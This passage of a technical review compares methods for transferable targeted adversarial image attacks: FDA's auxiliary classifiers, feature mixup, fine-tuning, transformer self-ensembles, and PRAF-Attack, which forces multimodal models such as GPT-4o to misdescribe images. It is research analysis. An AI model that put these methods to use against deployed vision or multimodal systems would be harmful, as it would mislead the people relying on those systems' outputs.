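| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 57.9% | 29.3% | 72.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG16 | 43.5% | 24.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 50.1% | 17.2% | 43.7% | 61.9% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG16 | 48.0% | 13.5% | 38.7% | 53.6% |

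With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, FDA did better in ten iterations than the logit attack did in 300. Its success rate was also two to four times that of the logit attack at 20 iterations, even though only the logit attack used resizing and smoothing. By 2023, attacks on the output had passed FDA's published figures for all four pairs, but they still used thirty times as many iterations.

The pictures also differ. Inkawhich and colleagues used validation images that both networks labelled correctly, with random targets. Zhao and colleagues used their 1,000 contest pictures and do not mention such a filter. Those pictures are 299 by 299 pixels, so the attacker can change 268,203 values instead of the usual 150,528. The choice of target also affects success. In a separate test, the logit attack's success rate fell from 83.8% when the target was the class ranked second for the clean picture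 to 52.8% when it was the class ranked last. Chance is a minor concern, since a rate of 72.5% on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and two other groups obtained 71.8% on the same dataset.

The gap of 14.6 points therefore combines the effect of attacking the logit instead of inner features with the effects of different iteration counts, transformations and pictures. A fair test would run FDA(5)+xent for 300 iterations with resizing and smoothing on the same 1,000 pictures, but no published study appears to have done this. *Logit Margin Matters* and Wei and colleagues both describe FDA and rerun the logit and cross-entropy attacks, but neither reruns FDA. The "FDA" in the results of *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* (2023) is the Feature Disruptive Attack, a different method.

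FDA might gain a good deal in such a test. Resizing should discourage perturbations that exploit quirks of the auxiliary classifiers, as it does for quirks of the surrogate. FDA could use the logit loss for its output term, and it could raise each auxiliary classifier's score instead of its log-probability, so that a layer would keep its weight in the total even when its classifier is confident. But the classifiers were trained only on feature maps from unpadded images, and their last unit is tied to particular positions, so they may need retraining on resized images. FDA may also have less to gain if its high success after ten iterations means that it converges early.

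The comparison also leaves out victims whose training data and classes differ from the surrogate's, the setting where FDA's inner layers mattered most. Adding the output loss there sometimes lowered FDA's success, which could be a problem for an attack that uses only an output loss. The closest test of the logit attack is on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels per picture. With four surrogates, the logit attack got the target or a similar label onto the list for 18 of 100 pictures, compared with 7 for cross-entropy. FDA has no result on that service.

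### What the auxiliary classifiers cost

The logit attack's clearest advantage is that it needs no preparation. Naseer and colleagues had already objected that FDA requires a labelled dataset, a classifier for each target class and a search for the best layers. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at five layers means training 5,000 classifiers on a total of 2.56 billion pictures. The classifiers also take a lot of storage. For the five layers chosen in ResNet-50, the classifiers for one class have about 5.5 million weights in total. A full set has 5.5 billion weights, which take up roughly 22 gigabytes in standard precision, while the surrogate itself has about 25 million weights.

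An attacker who targets only the fire truck class needs just five classifiers, which process 2.56 million pictures in total. Training the classifiers in parallel, as Inkawhich and colleagues suggest, saves time but does not reduce the total computation. Sharing each pass through the surrogate among the classifiers would reduce it, because one pass produces the feature maps for all five layers.

FDA could even take less compute overall if there are enough pictures to attack. It passes each picture forwards and backwards through the surrogate 10 times instead of 300. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward one, that saves the equivalent of 580 forward passes per picture. Extracting the features to train the five fire-truck classifiers takes 2.56 million forward passes, or 512,000 if the classifiers share the passes. The savings would make up for this after roughly 4,400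 pictures aimed at fire truck, or 900 with sharing. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, since this leaves out the compute for updating the classifiers.

The need for data is harder to reduce than the need for computation. Training even a single fire-truck classifier takes many labelled pictures of fire trucks and other things, while the logit attack needs only a downloaded network and the picture to be altered. The logit attack's advantage shrinks if the attacker also has to train the surrogate, as Inkawhich and colleagues told their reviewers.

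## Later targeted attacks on features without trained classifiers

The auxiliary classifiers account for most of the computation FDA requires. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups developed attacks that still used the surrogate's inner layers but trained no classifiers for them. To steer the image towards the target class, the earliest of these attacks used a single image of that class, as the Activation Attack had. Later ones used the surrogate's own output for this, and used the inner layers mainly to make the resulting image less specific to the surrogate.

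### Matching statistics instead of positions

In their statistic alignment attacks, Gao and colleagues kept the single target picture but changed how the attack compares two feature maps. They treated a map as a collection of $M$ short lists of numbers, one list for each position on the grid, with one number per channel. Write $s_i$ for the lists of the perturbed picture and $t_j$ for those of the target picture. The loss is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of whether two samples come from the same distribution:

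$$L = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j).$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two lists are. The loss compares every list with every other list, so their order doesn't matter, and moving a dog across the picture leaves the loss about the same.

Of the three kernels they tried, $k(s,t) = (s^\top t)^2$ worked best. Expanding the squares shows what it compares:

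$$L = \Big\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i s_i^\top - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j t_j t_j^\top \Big\|_F^2.$$

Each of the two matrices records, for every pair of channels, how strongly both are active in the same place. Suppose a layer has one channel for ears, one for snouts, and only two positions. In the target picture, both channels are active at the first position, giving the lists $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. In the perturbed picture, the ear is at one position and the snout at the other, giving $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each channel has the same mean and variance in both pictures, so comparing these statistics shows no difference. The squared kernel gives a loss of 0.5 because the ear and snout occur together only in the target picture. Gao and colleagues also tested the simpler comparison of means and variances, which takes less computation.

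They attacked 5,000 pictures for 20 iterations with a limit of 0.07 (about 18/255) and random target classes. The table gives targeted success.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Activation Attack | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Means and variances | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Squared kernel | 7.4% | 6.1% |

A better way of comparing features more than tripled the Activation Attack's success rate with the same single guide image. The rates were still well below those of plain FDA, which reached 12.6% and 18.1% on these pairs with fewer iterations and a tighter perturbation limit. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the squared kernel did slightly worse than the momentum attack on all three victims, and no method exceeded 1.2%.

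Many of the failed attacks had again already failed on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Of the pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to the target class, 14.9% also succeeded on DenseNet-121. Only 7.4% of all pictures succeeded on DenseNet-121, so ResNet-50 can have assigned at most half of all the pictures to the target class.

The layer sweep is more informative about FDA than the success rates are. With random targets, the best layer of ResNet-50 was block 3,4,5, the same layer where FDA had peaked. In VGG19 it was the convolution just before FDA's best one. This attack uses no auxiliary classifiers, so poorly trained ones cannot explain its peak. That weakens one of the main alternative explanations for FDA's layer curve, at least for ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 fits less well, because statistic alignment worked best late in its last block (6,12,24,14) and FDA worked best at the end of the block before.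 For an easier target, the label ranked second on the clean image, Gao and colleagues report 3,4,6,2 as ResNet-50's best layer in their main text but 3,4,5 in their appendix.

### Fine-tuning a finished attack

Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024) also removed the need for a target image. Their feature-space fine-tuning starts from an adversarial example made by another attack. It then runs a few more iterations to strengthen the features at one middle layer that favour the target class and weaken those that favour the original class.

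The surrogate's upper layers determine which features those are. Let $x'$ be the picture from the first attack, $z_t$ the target's logit, and $m_1, m_2, \dots$ random masks that blank out some of the pixels. The method measures how much each number in the feature map contributes to the target's logit, averaged over the masked copies:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_n \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial f_l}\Big|_{x' \odot m_n},$$

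where $C$ scales the result to length 1. The masks reduce the influence of contributions that depend on a particular arrangement of pixels. The same calculation for the true class $y$ on the clean picture gives $w_y$. The attack then keeps both sets of weights fixed and solves

$$\max_\delta \; (w_t - \beta w_y) \cdot f_l(x+\delta), \qquad \beta = 0.2.$$

Suppose the layer has two features, with target weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ and original-class weights $(0, 1)$. The combined weights are $(0.8, 0.4)$. The attack still raises the second feature, which supports both classes, but its weight is half that of the first feature instead of three quarters.

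This objective resembles an auxiliary classifier with a single linear layer. An FDA classifier learns its weights from about 1,300 photographs of the class, whereas fine-tuning takes them from the surrogate's gradients around one picture. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same first author, ran 160 iterations of an ordinary attack and then 10 of fine-tuning, with the usual limit of 16/255, and compared this with 200 iterations of the ordinary attack alone. The fine-tuning used the end of the third stage in ResNet-50, which is one block after FDA's best layer, and the end of the third block in DenseNet-121, which is FDA's best layer. The follow-up's ablation varies a weighting factor and not the layer, so it shows that these layers work but not that others would be worse.

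The tests covered twelve pairs of networks, with random targets. Averaging them for the logit attack gives the second column below.

| Attack | Average over twelve pairs | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit attack alone | 21.7% | 70.0% |
| With the Intermediate Level Attack | 26.3% | 73.5% |
| With feature-space fine-tuning | 27.7% | 75.3% |
| With averaged fine-tuning | 30.4% | 78.6% |

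The gains were larger for weaker starting attacks. Fine-tuning raised a cross-entropy attack from 44.9% to 60.4% on the pair in the last column, and from 19.0% to 45.3% in the other direction.

The second row suggests that most of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from going further at a middle layer in a direction the attack has already found, rather than from picking out the features of the target class. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) introduced an earlier way to fine-tune an adversarial example, intended to correct its overfitting to the surrogate. The method pushes the feature map further in the direction the first attack moved it, $f_l(x') - f_l(x)$. It does not calculate which features matter to which class, yet it produced more than three quarters of the average gain from feature-space fine-tuning. The direction does contain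 some information about the target, because a targeted attack produced it.

FDA's feature-distance term also increases the displacement from the original image's features. The fine-tuning results make it more plausible that this increase explains the term's large effect on targeted success.

The last row comes from the follow-up's own method. The image oscillates around a region where the attack works well, so Zeng and colleagues average its successive versions to bring it closer to the middle of that region. Each version counts 0.8 times as much as the next. They also mask patches instead of single pixels and smooth the weights, so averaging may not account for the whole improvement.

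Zeng and colleagues state in the 2024 paper's abstract that simple attacks with fine-tuning can match or beat methods that train classifiers or generators for each target. The follow-up tested this against two kinds of generators. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten target classes, the fine-tuned logit attack averaged 59.1%, while the better generator averaged 64.9%. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack led by 30.6% to 29.5%. The comparison did not include FDA, the only method on its list that trains classifiers.

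### Disturbing the surrogate during the attack

*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) also changes the surrogate's inner-layer features. Its method, clean feature mixup, runs the ordinary logit attack while repeatedly disturbing those features. The attack uses the target class only through its output logit, so it has no objective for the inner layers and does not model the distribution of the class's features.

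The method first passes a batch of clean pictures through the surrogate and stores their feature maps. In each later iteration, every chosen layer has a 10% chance of mixing a stored map into the current one:

$$f' = (1-\alpha)\odot f + \alpha \odot f^{c}.$$

Here $f$ is the current picture's map and $f^c$ is a stored clean map, either the picture's own or that of another picture in the batch. The mixing ratio $\alpha$ is drawn at random between 0 and 0.75, separately for each channel. If the perturbation has raised a wheel channel from 1 to 5 in the goose picture, mixing in the goose's own clean map with $\alpha = 0.4$ lowers it to 3.4. An attack that relied on that channel alone would lose part of its progress whenever mixing reduced it. So the attack needs other features that also lead to "fire truck", and one of these is more likely to matter to the victim. Mixing in a hippo's features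 has a similar effect, since it pulls the surrogate towards a competing class.

Byun and colleagues applied the mixing to all fully connected layers and to convolutions whose output is at most a sixteenth of the image's size, which they say usually happens after two pooling steps. If size means area, that includes nearly all of ResNet-50. They left out the earliest layers because low-level features change a lot when the attack randomly resizes the image, so mixing there might disturb the attack too much. They did not check this layer by layer, and their ablations only cover how to mix.

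Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, argued that random clean features make a weak opponent, because nobody chose them to hinder the attack. They added a second disturbance $\Delta$ that learns to do so. The picture minimises the loss while the disturbance maximises it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{\Delta}\; J(x+\delta;\, \Delta, t).$$

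At each layer, the attack first adds the learned disturbance and then mixes in clean features as before. The addition is small, with a length equal to 1% of that of the feature map $z$:

$$\bar z = z + 0.01\,\|z\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

Liang and colleagues carry the disturbance over from one iteration to the next, because a full search for the worst disturbance in every iteration would be slow. They update it at a random tenth of the layers, chosen by Byun and colleagues' rule, using the same backward pass that updates the picture.

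Both papers used the 1,000 contest pictures, 300 iterations, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and the logit loss. The table gives results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the baseline is the logit attack with random resizing and gradient smoothing. The papers' averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds, so the table's last row averages only the nine other convolutional networks.

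| Victim | Baseline | Clean feature mixup | Feature tuning mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81.9% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 66.3% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 23.3% | 59.3% | 66.6% |
| Xception | 13.2% | 51.1% | 56.1% |
| Average of nine victims | 44.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% |

Random mixing adds 28 points and the learned opponent another 3. The gains are largest on the Inception and Xception networks, which differ most from ResNet-50 in design. Mixing requires only one extra forward pass at the start and a little arithmetic in each iteration. Attacking two separately disturbed copies of the surrogate raised the average to 77.4% but nearly doubled the computation.

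Liang and colleagues' ablation shows that the disturbance must also leave the surrogate usable. When they mixed in clean features at every layer in every iteration, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean pictures correctly, and the attack almost never succeeded. With the learned disturbance alone, accuracy stayed at 65.3% and the success rate changed little. Adding occasional clean mixing to the learned disturbance made the attack work better.

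### The 2026 benchmark

Because the published comparisons use different baselines and pictures, Wang and colleagues reran many attacks in one framework. For targeted attacks they generally used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 300 iterations, with the contest pictures reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. The seven undefended victims are VGG-16, MobileNetV2, Inception-v3 and four transformers, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a set of patches. The five defences are adversarial training, randomised smoothing, HGD, NRP and DiffPure. In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked pictures. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. The other three try to remove the perturbation before the picture is classified.

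The table gives results for the five targeted attacks that the benchmark groups under new objective functions. The averages are calculated from the benchmark's figures for individual victim models.

| Attack | On ResNet-50 itself | Average of seven undefended victims | HGD | Best result on the other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 47.6% | 54.2% | 0.8% |
| Logit attack | 57.2% | 14.6% | 32.6% | 0.1% |
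| Logit margin | 56.5% | 14.4% | 30.8% | 0.1% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 9.2% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| Poincaré plus triplet | 100.0% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 0.1% |

Four of the defences reduced the success rates of all these attacks to almost zero. But HGD offered no visible protection against clean feature mixup, which succeeded more often against it than against the average undefended victim.

They don't apply to every attack either. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, had success rates of 36.3% to 48.8% against the same four defences. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the attacks in that group have limited effect on defences. The OPS figures are odd because the attack succeeded more than twice as often on the adversarially trained network (45.2%) as on an undefended VGG-16 (19.7%). Unless someone finds an error in them, they are the main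 exception to the pattern.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that manipulating intermediate representations consistently beats manipulating the final logits, but their own table does not support this. Of the three attacks they count as feature-based, clean feature mixup beat the logit attack, but fine-tuning and the Poincaré attack did worse than the logit attack on all seven undefended victims. The Poincaré attack does not belong in the group anyway, since by their own description its loss is defined on the logits.

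Clean feature mixup may not belong in this group either. Byun and colleagues' version optimises the target's logit, like the logit attack, and uses the inner layers only to disturb that optimisation. Of the five attacks in the benchmark, only fine-tuning maximises an objective at an inner layer, and it came fourth. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that disturbing inner features helps when attacking the output, but no evidence that inner features are a better target than logits.

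Fourth place is not a fair measure of fine-tuning, because its results depend on the attack it starts from. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that a fine-tuned cross-entropy attack from ResNet-50 reached 49.3% on VGG-16, compared with 61.9% for the logit attack alone and 64.1% for a fine-tuned logit attack. If the benchmark fine-tuned a cross-entropy attack, it would have ranked fine-tuning below the logit attack even though fine-tuning improves both attacks.

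The logit attack's results also look too low. On the surrogate itself, it reached the target label for only 57.2% of pictures, compared with 98.0% for Byun and colleagues' baseline with the same loss. On VGG-16 it reached 22.8%, compared with 65.4% in their tests. The benchmark's smaller pictures may contribute, and so may the training of the networks, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights that are more robust. The benchmark's standard attack loop also uses momentum but not random resizing, and the logit attack transfers much less well without resizing. The 33-point gap between clean feature mixup and the logit attack therefore probably overstates what mixing adds to a well-tuned logit attack. In Byun and colleagues' paper, which used such a baseline, the gap was 28 points over a different set of victims and 19 points on VGG-16.

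The targeted part of the benchmark did not test FDA, statistic alignment or feature tuning mixup, so it provides no direct evidence on whether the auxiliary classifiers are worth training.

### A better description of the class, or less overfitting

These gains have two competing explanations. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* attributes weak targeted transfer to attacks that do not characterise the target class's distribution well enough, so a better description of that class would improve the attack. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement* attributes it to overfitting to a surrogate that itself generalises only moderately well, and tries to improve the surrogate. On this view, the attack's description of the target is already adequate, and the attack needs *regularisation*, a constraint that rules out solutions that work on only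 one network.

Statistic alignment and FDA support the first explanation, because both beat the Activation Attack by describing the target better. Statistic alignment uses a description that doesn't depend on position, and FDA learns its description from many images.

The evidence favours regularisation as the explanation for why clean feature mixup works. One ablation mixed in only the clean features of the picture under attack, which contain no information about the target class or any other picture. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 lightly trained against adversarial examples, and the ten victim models were chosen to be difficult. Without any mixing, the attack's average success rate was 41.0%, calculated from Byun and colleagues' results for each victim. Mixing in the picture's own clean features raised this to 55.7%, and adding other pictures' features raised it to 61.9%. About 70% of the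 gain therefore came from just pulling the picture back towards where it began. The variety of the other pictures hardly mattered, since success was 61.4% with batches of five and 61.9% with batches of twenty.

An attack can reach high targeted success by disturbing the image, with no special treatment of inner features. In the benchmark, L2T, which searches for the best combination of image transformations in each iteration, averaged 77.6% on the seven undefended victims, and the Everywhere Attack averaged 54.0%. Both beat clean feature mixup, which disturbs inner features, though Wang and colleagues warn against comparing methods from different categories, mainly because they can be combined.

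It is less clear whether fine-tuning works by reducing overfitting. If so, it should help less on a surrogate that already produces more transferable perturbations, such as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. With that surrogate, fine-tuning lowered the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 from 78.6% to 76.0%, whereas it added 5 points with the ordinary ResNet-50. On VGG-16, however, it added nearly 6 points with the adversarially trained surrogate and only 2 with the ordinary one.

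Both explanations may be right, because regularisation needs a goal to act on. The logit attack already has a description of a fire truck, which the surrogate learned from the same 1.28 million photographs that FDA uses. But it lacks a way to choose which of the many changes that raise the fire-truck logit will also affect other networks. Statistic alignment started with a much poorer description, so a better one could improve it more.

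FDA(5)+xent may also gain mainly from regularisation. When the surrogate and the victim share their labels, the auxiliary classifiers can add little information about the class beyond what the surrogate's output already contains. If they mainly exclude perturbations that work only on the surrogate, clean feature mixup imposes a similar constraint without training auxiliary classifiers, and most of FDA's advantage in this setting should disappear once both attacks use mixup.

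The classifiers may be harder to replace when the victim's labels differ from the surrogate's. In that setting, adding the output loss sometimes lowered FDA's success. Mixing clean features into an attack on the output would not change the loss's objective, whereas classifiers at the middle layers provide a different one. The main tests of all four later methods used victims with the same classes as the surrogate, so they did not test this possible advantage of FDA.

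Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first would run the logit attack and FDA(5)+xent with and without clean feature mixup, for 300 iterations on the same images. If FDA mainly regularises, mixup should add much less to it than to the logit attack. However, mixup could still help FDA by keeping feature maps closer to the natural ones the auxiliary classifiers were trained on. The second experiment would retrain those classifiers on a tenth of the target photographs. A large drop in transfer would mean that FDA depends on an accurate description of the class. If transfer barely changed, a much rougher description would be enough, and an attacker would not need to collect 1,300 photographs per target.

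## Choosing layers in transformers and vision-language encoders

In the 2020 sweeps, targeted attacks transferred best when they used middle layers, but the sweeps covered only three convolutional networks. No comparable targeted sweep of a transformer seems to exist. Later experiments show that the inner layers of transformers are also useful to an attacker. But most of these experiments are untargeted, and the main targeted one doesn't report how deep its chosen layers were.

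### Blocks and tokens

A vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a grid of patches, typically 14 rows of 14, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a *patch token*. It adds one more token, the *class token*, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks with the same design. In each block, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last block, a linear classifier turns the class token into logits.

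A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so distant parts of an image first interact in later layers, whereas self-attention can combine them in the first block. The transformer DeiT-S also keeps its representation the same size throughout, with each of its 12 blocks producing 197 tokens of 384 numbers, or 75,648 numbers in total. A sweep over its blocks could therefore rule out changes in feature-map size as the cause of a peak. Some other transformers, such as Swin, shrink their grid in stages.

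### One shared classifier after every block

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, made use of this constant size. Because the class token has the same length after every block, the network's own final classifier $g$ can take it as input at any depth. With $f_1, \dots, f_{12}$ for the blocks, this gives twelve classifiers from one network:

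$$F_k(x) = g(f_k(\dots f_1(x))), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 12.$$

The attack sums the losses of all twelve as if they were separate surrogates, hence the name *self-ensemble*. It could push all twelve toward a target class, but the paper reports only untargeted results.

In three DeiT models, the ImageNet accuracy of the twelve classifiers was almost zero for the first six blocks and rose towards the last. The early blocks may still hold class information in a form that $g$ cannot use, because $g$ was trained only on the final class token.

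To correct this mismatch, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues trained a small *token refinement* module for each block and kept the rest of the network frozen. The module puts the patch tokens back on their grid, applies a convolutional block and averages the result into one list. A linear layer adjusts the class token, and the module passes the sum of the two lists to $g$. Refinement raised average accuracy across the blocks by 12 to 17 percentage points, with large gains in the early ones. Much of the class information was therefore available in earlier blocks than the accuracy without refinement had indicated.

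FDA trains a separate classifier for each layer and class, which would take billions of weights to cover all of ImageNet. Token refinement covers the same classes at all twelve blocks of DeiT-S with about 18 million additional weights and one pass through the training set. An FDA classifier separates one class, such as fire trucks, from everything else, whereas token refinement's shared classifier compares all 1,000 classes through a softmax. A targeted attack on the shared classifier might therefore use part of the perturbation to lower the scores of the classes closest to the target, as an attack with an ordinary output loss does.

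The table gives untargeted error rates on ResNet-152 for the momentum attack, with ten iterations and a limit of 16/255. Here an error is any change of label.

| Surrogate | Output only | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (5 million weights) | 45.6% | 45.6% | 54.0% |
| DeiT-S (22 million) | 45.1% | 49.5% | 61.7% |
| DeiT-B (86 million) | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |

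Refinement added 8, 12 and 16 points to the self-ensemble. The gains in block accuracy followed the same order, at 12.4, 15.2 and 16.7 points. Three models are a small sample, but the match suggests that an attack on inner layers depends on the quality of the classifiers as well as on the features. This makes it more plausible that classifier quality partly shaped FDA's layer curves.

Class information also builds up differently across architectures. MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without self-attention, had lower final accuracy than two transformers with added convolutions, but its early blocks separated the classes better. The self-ensemble with refinement raised the error rate that attacks from MLP-Mixer caused on DenseNet-201 by 24 points, compared with 11 and 15 points for attacks from the two transformers. The method also improved attacks from ResNet-50, though considerably less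 than those from DeiT-S, and ResNet-50 needed an extra layer at each stage to match the channel counts.

None of these experiments attacked one block at a time, so they cannot show which transformer layer is best to attack. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues said their method had an advantage over Inkawhich and colleagues' because it needs no layer search. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) objects that many transformers have too few class tokens for a self-ensemble, and that refinement requires the ImageNet training set. The first objection is weakened by the fact that an average of the patch tokens can replace a missing class token. The NeurIPS reviewer made the second objection about FDA.

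Newer untargeted attacks on transformers outperform the self-ensemble without using additional classifiers. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the self-ensemble with refinement averaged 62% on the seven undefended victims other than the benchmark's own vision transformer. Token gradient regularisation, which damps extreme gradients inside the blocks, averaged 69%, and LL2S, which thins out and shuffles the surrogate's attention, averaged 85%. The comparison is imperfect because the self-ensemble used its own trained surrogate.

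### A layer taken from earlier work

*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) describes the choice of layer as critical and dependent on the surrogate, but doesn't test this. It uses layer 18 of a VGG-16 surrogate, a choice taken from *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, which had found that layer best. Layer 18 is the eighth of VGG-16's 13 convolutions in the usual numbering, which also counts ReLUs and pooling steps.

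Nakka and Alahi found that an earlier generator, trained to push that layer's whole feature map away from its clean value, changed one channel strongly and left 424 of the 512 largely unaffected. They instead trained a separate generator for each channel, briefly at first, and kept the 40 that transferred best to a second network. Their top-ranked generator averaged 84.0% on 16 convolutional victim networks, compared with 71.5% for the earlier one, but only 25.0% on seven transformers. All these results are for untargeted attacks.

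Repeating the experiment at other layers would have taken a long time, because the brief training alone took 15 minutes per channel, or about 128 hours for one layer. The paper therefore provides evidence that channels within a good layer differ greatly, but no new evidence about which layer is best.

### Selecting layers by gradient agreement

In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study targeted attacks on multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker picks a target picture and tries to make the model describe the attacked picture as if it were the target.

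PRAF-Attack uses five image encoders as surrogates. Three are versions of CLIP, a vision-language encoder trained to give pictures and their captions similar lists of numbers. The basic objective is to make the final class token of the attacked picture point in the same direction as that of the target picture. PRAF-Attack adds losses at selected inner layers.

1. At the clean picture, compute the gradient $g$ of the final-layer loss, averaged over the five encoders.
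2. For each candidate layer $l$ of each encoder $n$, average the patch tokens and compute the gradient $g_{n,l}$ of a loss that aligns this average with the target's.
3. Score the layer by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:
$$S(n,l) = \frac{\langle g,\, g_{n,l}\rangle}{\|g\|_2\,\|g_{n,l}\|_2}.$$
4. Rank the layers by score and use those ranked first, third and fifth.

For an image with only two pixel values and $g = (3, 4)$, a layer with gradient $(4, 3)$ scores 0.96 and one with gradient $(4, -3)$ scores 0. Following the first layer's gradient, unlike the second's, also makes progress on the final-layer loss. Wang, Ma and colleagues skip ranks two and four to avoid choosing neighbouring layers with very similar features.

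The attack runs in three stages, each with a sharper version of the target picture, and selects layers again at the start of each stage. But it always computes the scores from the clean picture and the full-resolution target, so the selection depends more on the pair of pictures than on the attack's progress. It should hardly change between stages unless random cropping alters the gradients.

In an ablation with 100 image pairs, removing layer selection lowered the average targeted success rate across five victim models from 81.4% to 62.8%, the largest drop of any component. Success fell from 94% to 90% on LLaVA-1.6, but from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4. Removing the gradual sharpening lowered the average to 77.6%, and removing the filter that discards poorly matching patches lowered it to 76.2%.

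These rates are not comparable with targeted success rates on ImageNet, because they depend on a language model's score for how closely the victim's description of the attacked image matched its description of the target image. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. In the main test on GPT-4o, raising that threshold to 0.9 lowered the success rate from 92.5% to 20.6%.

The ablation is good evidence that inner layers help, but much weaker evidence for the selection rule. The patch filter works only at the selected layers, so removing the selection may have removed all the inner-layer losses. In a second test, the layers ranked first, third and fifth did better than the top three. Wang, Ma and colleagues don't report the depths of the selected layers or compare them with layers at a fixed depth. They also describe the ranking in the ablation as a similarity between features, not gradients,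 which leaves some doubt about which rule produced the numbers.

Another ablation suggests that the choice of tokens also matters. Average success on four open models was 91.8% with only the inner patch tokens, 86.8% with only the inner class tokens, and 93.8% with a mixture weighted three to one towards the patches.

### Three ways to choose

An attacker can choose a layer by testing candidates on a second model, following a rule about depth, or comparing gradients on the surrogates.

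| Method | What the attacker needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep on a second model | Another network and many trial attacks | The layer that works on this network also works on the unseen victim |
| Fixed rule by depth | Only the surrogate | The best layer lies at a similar depth across architectures, tasks and attacks |
| Gradient agreement | Surrogate gradients for each pair of pictures | Layers that agree with the final layers also transfer well |

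The sweep has the most support. Inkawhich and colleagues used it to choose single layers and in their greedy search, and success followed similar curves on different convolutional victims. No one has shown the same for transformers, but Nakka and Alahi's results are encouraging. With 40 perturbations to try per picture, their untargeted attack reached 51% to 54% success on transformers whether they ranked channels on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 or VGG-16 itself, so the network used for ranking made little difference.

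A fixed rule for choosing the layer takes the least computation but has the most evidence against it. *Exploring Transferable and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (2021) extends the Intermediate Level Attack, whose inner-layer objective contains no target class. Middle layers worked best there too, but the chosen layer was in the third stage of ResNet-101 and the second stage of ResNet-152, even though the two networks belong to the same family.

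The best depth also depends on what the attack does at the layer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) describes an untargeted attack that adds random noise to the surrogate's features. In ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, this attack worked best at the first layer, whereas FDA had worked best in the middle. In the transformer ViT-B/16, it worked best at block 5, but depth made little difference.

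*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* recommends measuring how strongly an initial attack disturbs each layer of the surrogate and choosing the last layer where the disturbance peaks. Like gradient agreement, this method needs no second model. Comparing the two directly on the same surrogates would take little compute, since both need only one set of attacks and gradients.

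None of the three methods has been used to test the 2020 explanation that features beyond the best layer become specific to the surrogate. A sweep finds the best layer without explaining why it is best, and a depth rule only assumes where it is. Gradient agreement comes closest to a test, because it seems to favour late layers. If their features are too specific to the surrogate, close agreement with its output should predict poor transfer. But PRAF-Attack compares each layer with the average gradient of five encoders, so a high score may mark features that several networks share. In that case, the rule and the explanation are compatible.

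Two versions of the score could separate these possibilities. One would compare each block of a transformer with that transformer's final gradient, and the other would compare it with the average gradient of the other encoders. Researchers would then attack from each block alone and measure targeted success on convolutional and transformer victims. Under the 2020 explanation, agreement with the surrogate's output should keep rising past the peak while agreement with the other encoders falls. If both kept rising as transfer fell, features specific to the surrogate would be a poor explanation for the decline.
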